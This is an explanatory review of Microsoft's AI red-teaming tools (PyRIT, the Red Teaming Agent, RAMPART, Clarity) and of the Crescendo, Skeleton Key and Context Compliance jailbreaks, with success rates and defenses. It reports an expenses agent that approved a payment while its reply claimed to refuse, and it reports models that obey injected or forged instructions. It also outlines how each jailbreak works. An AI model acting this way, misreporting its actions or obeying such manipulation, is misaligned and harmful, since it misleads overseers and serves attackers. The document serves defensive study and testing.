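The claim is plausible for the scoring alone. GPT-4o took between one and two seconds to score a reply in most of the leading configurations in *Scorer Metrics*, so it could score the 5,000 replies from the earlier example one after another in about three hours. But people then have to check the results. If 5% of those replies were real failures of the product, the refusal scorer would flag about 1,590 replies, of which only 240 would be real failures. Reading the flagged replies at a minute each would take more than 26 hours. That is still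 much less than four weeks, and the scorer would miss only about ten of the 250 real failures.

Bullwinkel and colleagues add that PyRIT moved the team from fully manual probing to testing with automated support, and that repeated trials help the team estimate how often a failure occurs. This is also Microsoft's own account, and it gives no figures. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) has "From Weeks to Hours" in its subtitle, but it is about a different product, from the company Dreadnode. In that product, a tester describes the goal in ordinary language and an agent assembles the attack. The paper groups PyRIT with tools that people must configure themselves.

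Microsoft has never presented PyRIT as a replacement for testers. The tool finds areas where a system looks weak, and people then explore them.

### The AI Red Teaming Agent

PyRIT originally suited people who could write Python and design an attack. In April 2025 Microsoft built it into Foundry, its cloud platform for developing AI applications, as a service for customers with less experience. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) describes how the service works. The customer selects an application and some categories of harm. A language model that Microsoft trained to write attacks produces the messages, PyRIT's converters disguise them, and other models score the replies. The customer gets a report of attack success rates by type of harm and attack complexity.

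According to Microsoft's documentation from 2025, the first version sent only single messages, handled only text, and covered violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. By default it tried ten objectives in each category. If it sent each objective only once, an application that complied with one request in five would still pass all ten tests in a category about 11% of the time.

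In a Microsoft demonstration, a developer ran the agent against one application with three different models inside it. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 2% with a small Llama 3.1 model and 12.5% with an even smaller model called Hermes 3. GPT-4o mini ran on Microsoft's cloud, where a content filter blocked many of the attacks. The other two ran in Ollama, a program for using models on one's own computer. The comparison is useful for choosing between the three complete set-ups, but it doesn't show how safe each model is without a filter.

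### Checking what an agent does

All these scores depend on what the model writes, which isn't enough for an agent because it can do harm with its tools and then write something reassuring. In *Day 24｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰*, the developer 大魔術熊貓工程師 (2026) constructed a small example. PyRIT sent an expenses agent a message from someone who claimed to be standing in for the manager and asked it to approve a payment. The agent apologized and said it couldn't help with unauthorized approvals, but the accounts showed that it had already approved the payment. A scorer given only the agent's reply would have recorded a safe result.

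The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026), an evaluation from outside Microsoft, comes to a similar conclusion. It finds the toolkit good at holding hostile conversations and logging the results. But PyRIT has no built-in way to represent an agent's permissions, its internal state or how its tools run. A tester can tell a model that it has lost its administrator role and see how it replies, but this doesn't test whether the software has actually removed the access. The evaluators seem to have used an older release, since they stored their records in a database that the current documentation no longer mentions.

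Microsoft had begun to fill this gap in the AI Red Teaming Agent. The extension that Microsoft (2025) announced in November of that year added three kinds of test for agents, along with a new attack:

- For *sensitive data leakage*, the service fills imitation databases and password stores with invented records and tries to get the agent to reveal them. The scorer flags anything in the format of, say, a bank account number, even if the agent made the number up.
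- For *prohibited actions*, the customer lists what the agent must never do, or must not do without a person's approval, such as changing a password. The scorer checks the agent's tool calls as well as its replies. Microsoft requires someone to confirm the list before the tests run.
- For *task adherence*, the service checks whether the agent did what the user wanted, kept to the rules, and used only the tools and steps that the developer allowed. An agent can fail this without any attacker.
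- The new attack is indirect prompt injection. The service hides an instruction in an email or document, has an imitation tool return it to the agent, and checks whether the agent carries it out.

Imitation tools keep the tests from doing real damage, but they don't reproduce any mistakes in the real ones, such as a database that gives the agent more access than it needs. By November 2026 the service was part of Microsoft Foundry Safety, which Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* describes as containing both tests and the controls that restrict agents while they run.

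### RAMPART and Clarity

The AI Red Team usually sees a product when it is nearly finished and changing the design is expensive. In May 2026 Microsoft released two free tools for use earlier in development, RAMPART and Clarity, which it had already used internally, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*.

RAMPART uses PyRIT's attacks but is meant for the engineers who build an agent. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that these engineers write safety tests in the same form as their other software tests and can run them automatically whenever the code changes. For the email assistant from earlier, an engineer could put a message with a hidden instruction in a test mailbox, ask the assistant for a summary, and fail it if it sends any mail or includes the scammer's link. RAMPART can check which tools the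 agent used and what changed as a result. Its most developed tests are for indirect prompt injection.

Because agents vary from run to run, an engineer can repeat a test and set a pass mark. Microsoft's example is an action that must be safe in at least 80% of runs. If the test runs ten times, this allows up to two failures. An agent that fails 10% of runs will then pass the test 93% of the time. If a code change raises its failure rate to 30%, it will still pass 38% of the time. Microsoft promises that a flaw with its own test "never silently regresses", but with so few runs it easily could. The pass mark is also low for a security test, since an attacker can keep trying.

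Clarity is designed for use before any code exists, when PyRIT would have nothing to attack. It takes the team through questions about what the product is for and what could go wrong. Several AI reviewers separately examine the plan, considering security, human error, attackers and daily operation, and the team sorts through the failures they suggest. Clarity saves the team's decisions as text files next to the code. If the product's purpose later changes, Clarity marks the old list of failures as possibly out of date.

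A plan like this doesn't show that the finished agent is safe, and in September 2026 Microsoft connected Clarity to a series of tests. *Microsoft открыла инструмент, который находит дыры и риски в ИИ-агентах* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes a demonstration with a billing agent meant to handle one customer's account. Clarity identified the risk that the agent would reveal somebody else's data, and a second tool turned this risk into test conversations. The agent failed 12 of the 40 relevant ones, or 30%. Another tool then generated a rule that blocks any request for a different account, and the failure rate fell to 5.9%. The agent also stopped refusing legitimate requests, so the improvement didn't come from blocking legitimate use.

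This is a promising result from one constructed example. No whole number out of 40 gives 5.9%, so the second run must have included a different number of conversations. The tools also derived the rule from the same tests they used to evaluate it, and new attacks might reveal cases it doesn't cover.

### Helping attackers as well

Criminals can download PyRIT too, which is the obvious objection to it. The AI Red Team wants to make attacks cost more than they bring in, but a free tool that writes, disguises and scores thousands of messages makes attacks cheaper. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this, applying to PyRIT the remark that the more powerful a tool is, "the greater the benefit or damage it can cause".

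Microsoft replies that sharing such tools helps the industry because other organizations can use them to find flaws in their own systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect PyRIT to improve as its underlying models do, which should help red teams stay ahead.

Attackers also had alternatives from the start. Microsoft's 2024 announcement mentions garak, a free scanner, and PAIR, an academic method for automating attacks. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* lists ten open-source tools, two of which, garak and Promptfoo, have far more followers than PyRIT on the code-sharing site GitHub. Withdrawing PyRIT now would inconvenience very few attackers. But every maker of such a tool can say the same, and together the tools have made attacks easier. PyRIT's documentation invites contributors to add attacks from research papers, which saves later users the work of reproducing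 them.

Defenders get more out of the tool than attackers in some situations. A company can run thousands of attacks on its own product before release and fix what it finds. An outsider who does the same to a commercial chatbot risks losing their account. This advantage disappears with open-weight models, which an attacker can test privately for as long as they like. It also doesn't help a small business that puts a chatbot on its website and never tests it.

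Microsoft's announcements don't include figures for how many flaws other organizations have fixed thanks to PyRIT or how often criminals have used it. PyRIT's code is public, but customers can use the model Microsoft trained to write attacks for Foundry only through the company's own service.

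## Crescendo: a jailbreak spread over several turns

Crescendo is a jailbreak spread over several turns, so no single message needs to ask openly for anything forbidden. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), all at Microsoft, described it in April 2024 in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* and presented it at the USENIX Security conference the following year. The attacker starts with a harmless question related to the forbidden subject, then moves toward the goal in small steps, each building on what the model has just written. For most goals, the quickest successful attack took fewer than five turns.

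In *Crescendo*, a later account for a wider technical audience, Russinovich and Salem (2025) give the example of an article that calls climate change a hoax. A model would probably refuse a direct request to write one. The attacker instead asks what skeptics argue, then asks for a summary of the arguments, then for the summary as a blog post, and finally for a more persuasive version. A student preparing for a debate might well send the first two messages.

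A filter that checks one user message at a time has little evidence of a Crescendo attack. The message may only ask the chatbot to make a text more persuasive, which is a common request, and the text itself is in the model's previous reply, which the filter doesn't check. Blocking every such request would block many harmless ones. A filter can match the wording of a role-play prompt that circulates on forums, but Crescendo has no fixed wording. A filter on the model's output has a better chance because it checks the finished article, although it would still have to recognize misinformation.

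Russinovich and colleagues first tried the attack by hand, on seven combinations of chat service and model. They allowed themselves four attempts at each of ten goals, and when a model refused, they usually edited the message and resent it. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 cases. In two of these, the Gemini chat service's output filter caught the text, and they confirmed the jailbreak by running the same model without the filter.

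### What makes the last request work

Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door technique from psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small favor become more likely to agree to a large one. To investigate why Crescendo works on a language model, they ran an experiment on LLaMA-2 70b, a model from Meta. Its parameters are public, so they could see the probability of each possible next word.

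The goal was a paragraph containing a well-known swear word. The full attack had three messages, which asked first for a short history of English profanity, then for a short history of the word itself, and finally for a paragraph "using it". This model tended to begin refusals with "I", as in "I cannot", and compliant answers with "Sure", so the researchers used the probability of "Sure" as the success rate.

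| Messages sent | Compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of profanity, history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, paragraph "using it" | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the last one names the word | Under 1% |

The final messages in the bottom two rows ask for the same paragraph after the same conversation, and differ only in that one names the word and the other refers back to it. The model's refusals evidently depended more on how the latest message looked than on what the answer would contain. The other rows show that the earlier conversation matters too. The model would probably refuse the request for the word's history on its own, but almost certainly comply when a more mundane question came first.

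The researchers also fed in the model's own earlier reply one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance mostly rose with each sentence, except where one mentioned that the word was controversial. When they deleted the most influential sentence, the probability still reached 100%, so no single sentence was responsible.

This is good evidence about cause because the researchers deliberately changed the input and watched the output change. But they tested one model, one mild goal and one wording of each message, and they measured the first word of an answer rather than a finished paragraph. Removing the opening question also shortens the conversation, so the gradual approach may matter less than the amount of related text.

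In *SoK*, a review of 45 multi-turn attacks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of gradual escalation from that of extra turns. They compared FITD, a close relative of Crescendo named after the foot-in-the-door technique, with asking for the harmful content outright and with rephrasing the same request after each refusal for about as many turns as FITD. On GPT-4o, the outright request worked 12% of the time, rephrasing 18% and FITD 71%. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 5%, 9% and 44%, so extra turns alone made little difference on either model.

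Their other experiment kept the number of questions fixed and varied the order. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions grew steadily more harmful and 48% of the time when they were shuffled. On Mistral, both orders worked every time. The increasingly harmful order did best or tied for best on all seven models, but these models were old and mostly weak.

The opening question made a huge difference in the profanity experiment, but evidently not every multi-turn attack needs all its steps. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took successful conversations from two other automated attacks, deleted messages from the beginning, and sent the rest to the model in a new conversation. On average, about half the messages were enough to get equally far. When an attack had taken two turns, the last message alone was enough more than half the time.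 The deleted messages may still have helped the attacker work out what to ask later.

### The automated version

Carrying out Crescendo by hand takes patience, so Russinovich and colleagues built Crescendomation to automate it. The tool works much like the other automated conversations in PyRIT. The attacking model, which was GPT-4 in their tests, also receives a description of the method with some successful examples, and a log of its earlier questions with summaries of the answers.

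The judge model estimates how much of the goal each reply achieves and explains its verdict. A second judge checks the explanation, because the first judge, also GPT-4, sometimes found that a reply did everything the task required but still marked it as a failure because such content would break its safety rules. The second judge reverses these verdicts.

If the target refuses, the tool also removes the refused message from the target's conversation and tries a different one, up to ten times. The target then has no record of having refused, while the attacking model keeps a note of what failed. How much this helped depended on the goal. Without it, the tool got the target to write a misleading post about an election every time, but rarely a racist manifesto.

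Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendomation with four other attacks on 50 tasks from AdvBench, generally running each attack ten times per task. They report the average success rate, which is the share of all runs that worked, and the share of tasks on which at least one run worked.

| Attack | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, at least once | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
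| Crescendomation | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreak | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

On GPT-4, 281 of Crescendomation's 500 runs worked, and they covered 49 of the 50 tasks. The other methods come much closer on the second measure, the share of tasks where an attack worked at least once, which is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying. The many-shot jailbreak, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, worked in 37% of runs on GPT-4. If every task had been equally easy for it, ten runs per task would have produced at least one success on about 99% of them. The actual figure was 86%, so some tasks must have been much harder for it than others. Chain of Attack has the same figure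 in both columns because its design already includes parallel attempts and the researchers ran it unmodified, so its "at least once" figure is a poor comparison with the others.

The paper's abstract gives Crescendomation's lead on GPT-4 as "29-61%", which is the gap in success rates divided by Crescendomation's own rate. In percentage points, the lead is between 16 and 34.

The rates call for some caution because GPT-4 was both the attacker and the judge, and in half of the comparison also the target. A run also counted as a success if the judge approved any reply in it, so one mistaken approval could turn a failed run into a success. The researchers read the highest-scoring replies themselves to remove false successes. They also repeated the test on GPT-4 with 100 tasks from another collection, HarmBench, where Crescendomation averaged 63.2% and the many-shot jailbreak 38.9%. Crescendomation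 failed completely on nine of those tasks, but the researchers then achieved all nine by hand.

All of these rates belong to the models of early 2024, which are long out of date.

### The first defenses

Russinovich and colleagues tried two published defenses on GPT-4, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization. Both wrap every user message in extra text that tells the model to put safety first. The defenses reduced the attack's success rate on the harder goals, such as a recipe for a toxin, but made little difference when the goal was political misinformation or a violent story. When the researchers doubled the number of turns and rephrasings, the attack succeeded on at least one goal that Self-Reminder had blocked.

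These defenses are easy to add, but a reminder to behave well helps most when the model can recognize a request as harmful, and most of Crescendo's messages look harmless.

The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft about the attack three months before publishing. One of the five companies worked with them to improve its filters. Microsoft described its response in *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails*. According to SC Media, the company added a filter that looks at the pattern of a whole conversation, and an "AI Watchdog", a separate model, trained on hostile prompts, that checks the main model's input and output.

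Over a year later, Russinovich and Salem wrote that they knew of no defense against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. That is odd, because Microsoft had already announced the conversation filter. Perhaps they meant that nobody had published another defense that worked reliably. Their 2024 paper had also suggested training models on conversations that Crescendomation generates.

### Why training on single messages carries over badly

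In another paper from the AI Red Team and its collaborators, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for an explanation. They studied a small Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and a version that other researchers had hardened with "circuit breakers". A model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into long lists of numbers as it processes the text. Circuit-breaker training changes these lists for harmful content, so that the model breaks off or produces gibberish if it starts to write something harmful.

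Circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues used PyRIT to run Crescendo about 20 times on each of ten goals. It succeeded 64.2% of the time on the ordinary model and 54.2% on the one with circuit breakers. The protection did help with some goals, such as getting a petrol bomb manual, where the rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1%.

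To find out why, the researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations for 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with one message and one reply. It classified unseen examples of the same kind with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then took the final, harmful reply from a successful Crescendo conversation and changed only how much of the conversation came before it.

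The classifier labeled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful when the researchers included more turns. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the share of harmful tokens rose sharply. The model's internal representation of the same words therefore looked mostly harmless when the request was gradual. This would explain why the circuit breakers failed, since they were trained on single exchanges to react to an internal pattern that Crescendo mostly avoids.

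Two further tests complicate the 2024 explanation, which gave a large role to the model's own words. When the researchers pasted the whole conversation into one user message, the classifier's results hardly changed, so the model didn't seem to place special trust in its own earlier replies. Hiding those replies from the model made the final answer look more harmful in some cases but made little difference in others, where the user's messages apparently had most of the influence.

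The evidence is thin, though. The detailed analysis covers five conversations, which the researchers conducted by hand because the automatic scores didn't always match their definition of success. Both models are versions of the same small model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that a classifier trained only on single exchanges may be reacting to something else about long conversations. Putting an unrelated chat before the same harmful reply would help settle this.

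However, the gap between multi-turn and single-message attacks doesn't depend on their interpretation. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which people jailbreaking models by hand over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench, while strong defenses kept the success rate of automated single-message attacks below 10%.

### An attacker that doesn't read the replies

Crescendomation adapts each message to the target's last answer, but Microsoft Research staff and outside colleagues have since shown that an attacker doesn't need to do this. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to plan all the messages of a multi-turn jailbreak before the conversation starts.

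In the first stage of training, the model learns from its own examples to produce usable sequences of messages without refusing. In the second, it improves the sequences through reinforcement learning, trying different ones and receiving a score for each. Multi-turn attacks often fail because the conversation drifts away from the original goal and ends in something harmless, so a sequence earns a high score only if it keeps to the goal and is likely to draw out a detailed answer.

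On AdvBench, SEMA succeeded on an average of 80.1% of tasks across three target models with one attempt each. The target's replies stay in the conversation, so the result fits the idea that context builds up. But the attacker no longer has to read those replies, which makes the attack simpler to run and easier to reuse on other models.

### How newer models hold up

The best test of Crescendo itself on newer models is Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*. They ran it on 21 models with the same 159 HarmBench tasks and the same judge, and with a controlled budget. They also built a stronger attack that combines Crescendo's way of writing messages with the retry rules of X-Teaming, an attack that uses several cooperating models. Some of the results:

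| Target | Crescendo | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 25% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 84% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 87% | 99% |

With 159 tasks, a gap of a few points could easily be chance, but the overall spread is far too large to be. Some developers had made real progress against an attack that had been public for two years, while others had made very little. For the commercial models, the figures are for the whole service, including any filters, so they don't show whether better training or better filtering made the difference.

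Zhang and colleagues also show how much success rates depend on the set-up. On GPT-5, X-Teaming's rate fell from 57% to 32% when they limited its retries and restarts, while Crescendo's stayed at about 25%. The choice of judge mattered even more. On GPT-4o, FITD's rate was 87% by its own judge and 18% when three judges had to agree, while Crescendo's fell only from 74% to 65%. Since Li and colleagues used FITD to compare gradual requests with persistent ones, the size of the gap they found may also depend on the judge.

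Companies have since replaced most of the commercial models in that table. Wei and colleagues tested more recent ones in October 2026, using X-Teaming instead of Crescendo. In five turns, it succeeded on 14% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, 24% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 47% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. These five-turn rates can underestimate how often a longer attack would succeed. When Wei and colleagues gave the failed attacks five more turns, continuing the conversation raised the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22%. Going back to the most promising point, and keeping only the messages needed to reach it, raised it to 34%.

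Anthropic's 2026 models look stronger in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), although the attacks there rewrite a single prompt and don't build up a conversation. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The strongest attack, which searches through many versions of a prompt and learns from the refusals, worked on 8.5% of requests with Opus 4.8, 5.0% with Fable 5 and 8.8% with Fable 5.1. Franco also tried fixed tricks, such as encoding the request, on two models, and they worked at most 0.2% of the time.

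Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three and did worst overall on the attacks all three faced, but Franco had switched to a newer attacking model by then, which may explain part of the difference. The low rates don't establish that these models would resist Crescendo equally well. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, found that prompts that look benign by themselves can become effective jailbreaks within a conversation.

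### Defenses that read the whole conversation

Zhang and colleagues tested three defenses against the combined attack, and none helped much. The Neural Barrier Function addresses harm spread over several turns by following the whole conversation and trying to stop it before it turns harmful. The other two defenses rewrite or correct text on its way in or out. The attack succeeded on 84% of tasks with an unprotected GPT-4o and on 80% to 86% with one of the defenses in place. On Llama 3 70B, the rate fell from 89% to between 79% and 84%.

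Newer designs make a separate decision at every turn. One of them, TurnGate, learns to allow or block each exchange. Wei and colleagues examined how many later turns its training needs to take into account, since blocking an early message might prevent harm several turns later. Training each decision on the result of that turn alone worked nearly as well as training it on everything that followed. This should make such filters easier to train, but the experiment compared ways of training TurnGate and didn't test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

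A filter that reads every turn can also miss attacks, which Li and colleagues explain by how much text a filter needs to detect the intent. One message is enough for a few attacks, while Crescendo and its relatives require the whole conversation. But an attacker can also split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, ask for each in a separate conversation, and combine the answers. To detect this, a filter would have to connect conversations that may come from different accounts, and the provider would have to monitor its ordinary users much more closely as well.

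## Skeleton Key and the Context Compliance Attack

Crescendo takes several carefully chosen messages, but Microsoft has also published two jailbreaks that take much less skill, Skeleton Key in June 2024 and the Context Compliance Attack in March 2025. It announced both like security advisories, which describe a software flaw, list the affected products and tell customers how to protect themselves. Skeleton Key exploits how developers train models, and the Context Compliance Attack exploits how many services store conversations.

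### A request to amend the rules

In a Skeleton Key attack, the user asks the model to add to its rules rather than drop them, so that it answers every request and puts a warning before anything it would otherwise have refused. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* gives an example in which a model first refuses to explain how to make a petrol bomb. The user then claims that the setting is educational and that the researchers are trained in safety, and asks for the rule change. The model agrees and gives the instructions, preceded by a warning.

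Microsoft classes this as "forced instruction-following". The trick probably works because developers train models to be both helpful and careful, and adding a warning seems to be a way to do both. The warning doesn't make the response safer, since the text below it is the same. Once the model has accepted the change, the user can ask directly for other forbidden things, without Crescendo's gradual approach.

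Microsoft tested the attack in April and May 2024, and it worked on seven models: Llama 3 70B, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. According to Microsoft, all seven complied fully with requests about explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. The attack doesn't give the user access to other people's data or control of the system, so the damage depends on what the model already knows and can do.

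### Ranking instructions by source

GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key when the request came in the user's message, but not when it came in the system prompt. Most products built on GPT-4 don't let users write the system prompt, but programmers can write it when they send requests to the model through its API. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4's distinction between the two kinds of message was making it harder for attackers to override the rules.

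*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) had proposed training models to make this distinction, by analogy with operating systems, which give their core full control of the machine and ordinary programs much less. A language model without any ranking treats every instruction as if it came from the core. Under the proposal, the model is trained to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. The developer's system prompt ranks above the user's requests, and text from web pages and other tools ranks lower still.

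The ranking depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more weight to anything labeled as a system message, so the training helps an attacker who can get text under that label.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, measured how much the label matters. They built a sales chatbot and tried to make it reveal its system prompt, write computer code, or send a malicious link through a company messaging tool. They placed the attacker's instructions in a system message, a forged earlier reply from the chatbot, or an ordinary user message. The table shows the results for five OpenAI models with a loosely worded system prompt. Each figure is based on 50 runs.

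| Position of the attacker's instructions | Revealed system prompt | Wrote code | Sent malicious link |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | 54% | 98% | 30% |
| Forged earlier reply | 34% | 52% | 4% |
| User message | 12% | 0% | 2% |

The ranking clearly worked for these models, but not for every model. Three Gemini models sent the malicious link in every run when the instruction came in a user message. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also reports that a model can internally give too much weight to the user's request, even after being trained to put the system prompt first.

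GPT-4's resistance to Skeleton Key fits the same pattern, but it is only one model, and Microsoft gives no success rates for it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o also received system and user messages under separate labels, yet the attack still worked on both. Separate labels are evidently not enough unless the model is also trained to follow them. Giving the system prompt priority also doesn't help when the attacker is a customer who is allowed to write it. To stop such an attacker, the provider needs some rules that no system prompt can change.

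### A conversation that never happened

A chat model needs the earlier messages each time it receives a new one. Some services store this history on their own servers. Many APIs instead rely on the customer's software to store it and send the whole conversation with every request. This saves the provider from storing everyone's chats, but it also lets the customer include replies the model never gave.

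The Context Compliance Attack takes advantage of this. Suppose an attacker wants a threatening letter. They write a false conversation history in which the assistant has discussed intimidation, said it could provide more, and asked whether the user would like a sample letter. They then add one real message, "yes", and send everything to the model. The offer looks like the model's own, so the model writes the letter.

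*Trojan Horse Prompting* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to a gap in training. Developers teach models to be wary of users but don't usually teach them to doubt their own past replies, because the replies in the training data are examples of good behavior. The paper compares this to a website that checks a password at login and then trusts every later request. But the label marking a reply as the model's own may matter less than this explanation suggests. In the AI Red Team's study of Crescendo, pasting a whole conversation into a single user message hardly changed how the model represented the harmful reply.

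Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, tried the attack on 18 models and 11 tasks, with five attempts at each. They counted a task as a success if any attempt worked, and checked the output by hand. Most successes came on the first attempt. An accompanying post of the same title from Microsoft's Security Response Center covers 20 models and 10 tasks. The attack worked in 162 of the 200 combinations, including one that Microsoft marks in brackets.

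Failures on two of the models, both versions of Llama 2, account for 20 of the other 38. On the remaining 18 models, the attack worked 90% of the time. Llama 2 was the oldest family in the test, and it probably resisted because of general caution rather than because it spotted the forgery. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary et al., 2025) describes the smallest version of Llama 2 as very conservative and cites earlier findings that it often refuses harmless requests.

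Microsoft's post adds that Copilot and ChatGPT were not susceptible because they keep the conversation on their servers. The attack did work on GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used, when the testers could supply the conversation history themselves, so a model's vulnerability to the attack can depend on the service through which it is used.

### Which weakness has a complete fix

Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies. The provider can store the conversation history itself, which they say could be expensive for a service with many users, or it can sign the history. To sign it, the server uses a secret key to compute a code from the conversation and sends the code with each reply. When the client sends the conversation back with the next message, the server checks the code. If anyone has changed the earlier messages, the code won't match and the server can reject the request.

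Such a check can detect tampering almost perfectly. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) tested one on stored conversations in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, and it caught all 126 cases of tampering for each model with no false alarms.

However, a signature only proves that the conversation took place. A Crescendo attack would pass the check because it produces a real conversation. An attacker can also put imitation text where no signature applies. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes adding a passage to a request that justifies compliance and is written to look like the model's own private reasoning. Ordinary jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time on the OpenAI models in the study, but the forged reasoning succeeded 17% to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 series and over 80% on o4-mini. The models mistook part of a user's message for their own reasoning, even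 though nobody had changed the history.

Signing is also awkward for honest developers, who may want to shorten a long conversation or add sample replies to show the model a format. It does little for open-weight models. Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into the model, but someone with the model's parameters could presumably alter or remove it. A model that recognized forged replies would help here. *Sockpuppeting* (Do, 2026) reports that early research suggests some newer models, particularly Claude Opus 4.5, can detect inserted text.

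Skeleton Key has no equivalent fix. The user actually sent the message, so there is no forgery to detect, and the provider has to stop the model from agreeing to it. Giovanny and colleagues show how hard this is for a filter, although they tested whether models accepted false statements, not whether the models produced forbidden content. Their best filters blocked every instruction that had a recognizable form. When the instructions were reworded to remove the recognizable signs, 47.7% to 49.5% succeeded, about as many as with no filter. Older pattern-matching defenses also flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions.

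Microsoft recommends that developers defend against Skeleton Key by filtering the input and output, writing a system prompt that forbids attempts to weaken the rules, and using a separate AI system to watch for repeated abuse. Each defense only makes the attack less likely to succeed, whereas a provider can stop the Context Compliance Attack entirely on its own service by signing its conversation histories.

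### The advisory as a form of publication

An advisory suits readers with a product to protect. Someone running a chatbot on Mistral Large in June 2024 could learn that the model was vulnerable, see roughly how the attack worked and choose a defense the same day. Microsoft also added both attacks to PyRIT, so developers could test their own systems instead of relying on Microsoft's list. Some of the advice also advertises Microsoft's cloud products, but the kinds of defense it recommends are available elsewhere.

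The format works less well for measuring how dangerous an attack is. A list of affected versions is often enough for ordinary software, but a model's answers vary, so readers also need to know how often the attack works. Microsoft doesn't say how many requests it sent in the Skeleton Key tests. If it sent each model one request on each of the eight subjects and all eight worked, the true success rate could still be as low as 69% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 successes in a row, the lower limit would be 97%.

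The work on the Context Compliance Attack is more informative because it shows results by model and task. But each tick means only that the attack worked at least once in five attempts, which doesn't show how reliable it is. An attack that worked on 37% of attempts for every model and task would get a tick 90% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, given how many tasks succeeded on the first attempt, but Russinovich and Salem don't report it. Some results also differ between the two publications. In the paper, the attack fails to get a pipe bomb manual from any of the four OpenAI models, but in the post it succeeds with all four. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference.

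Neither publication includes a control, such as sending the same requests five times without the false history. *Automating Deception* (2025) shows why a control is useful by comparing multi-turn attacks with and without the earlier conversation. For requests about illegal activities, the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini rose from 0.7% to 33.5% with the conversation included, which is strong evidence that the context caused the failures. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near zero, and with some GPT models the context made attacks seeking offensive content less successful.

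Researchers can report this kind of detail without helping attackers much. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, by Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), some of them at Microsoft, tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful prompts, both unaltered and disguised by known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, possibly because they detected the jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues withhold the attack prompts but let approved auditors examine the evidence. Microsoft could have published its sample sizes and success rates for Skeleton Key in the same way.

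### What the vendors changed

Microsoft told the affected companies about Skeleton Key before publishing. It updated its Copilot assistants and set Prompt Shields, its detector for hostile input, to block the attack on models it manages in its cloud. Microsoft doesn't report what the other companies did.

The design that the Context Compliance Attack exploits is still common. Anthropic's API documentation, for example, still tells customers to supply the earlier turns of a conversation themselves. Some providers have restricted a related feature called prefill, which lets a customer write the opening words of the model's next reply. An attacker can use it to start the reply with an agreement. Do found that OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock service and Anthropic (from Claude 4.6 onward) rejected requests that ended with prefilled text. Do also tested eleven models with 420 attempts each. The prefill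 attack worked 15.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.3% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.4% on GPT-4o, which accepted prefilled text through Microsoft's Azure cloud. It never worked on the three models whose providers blocked it.

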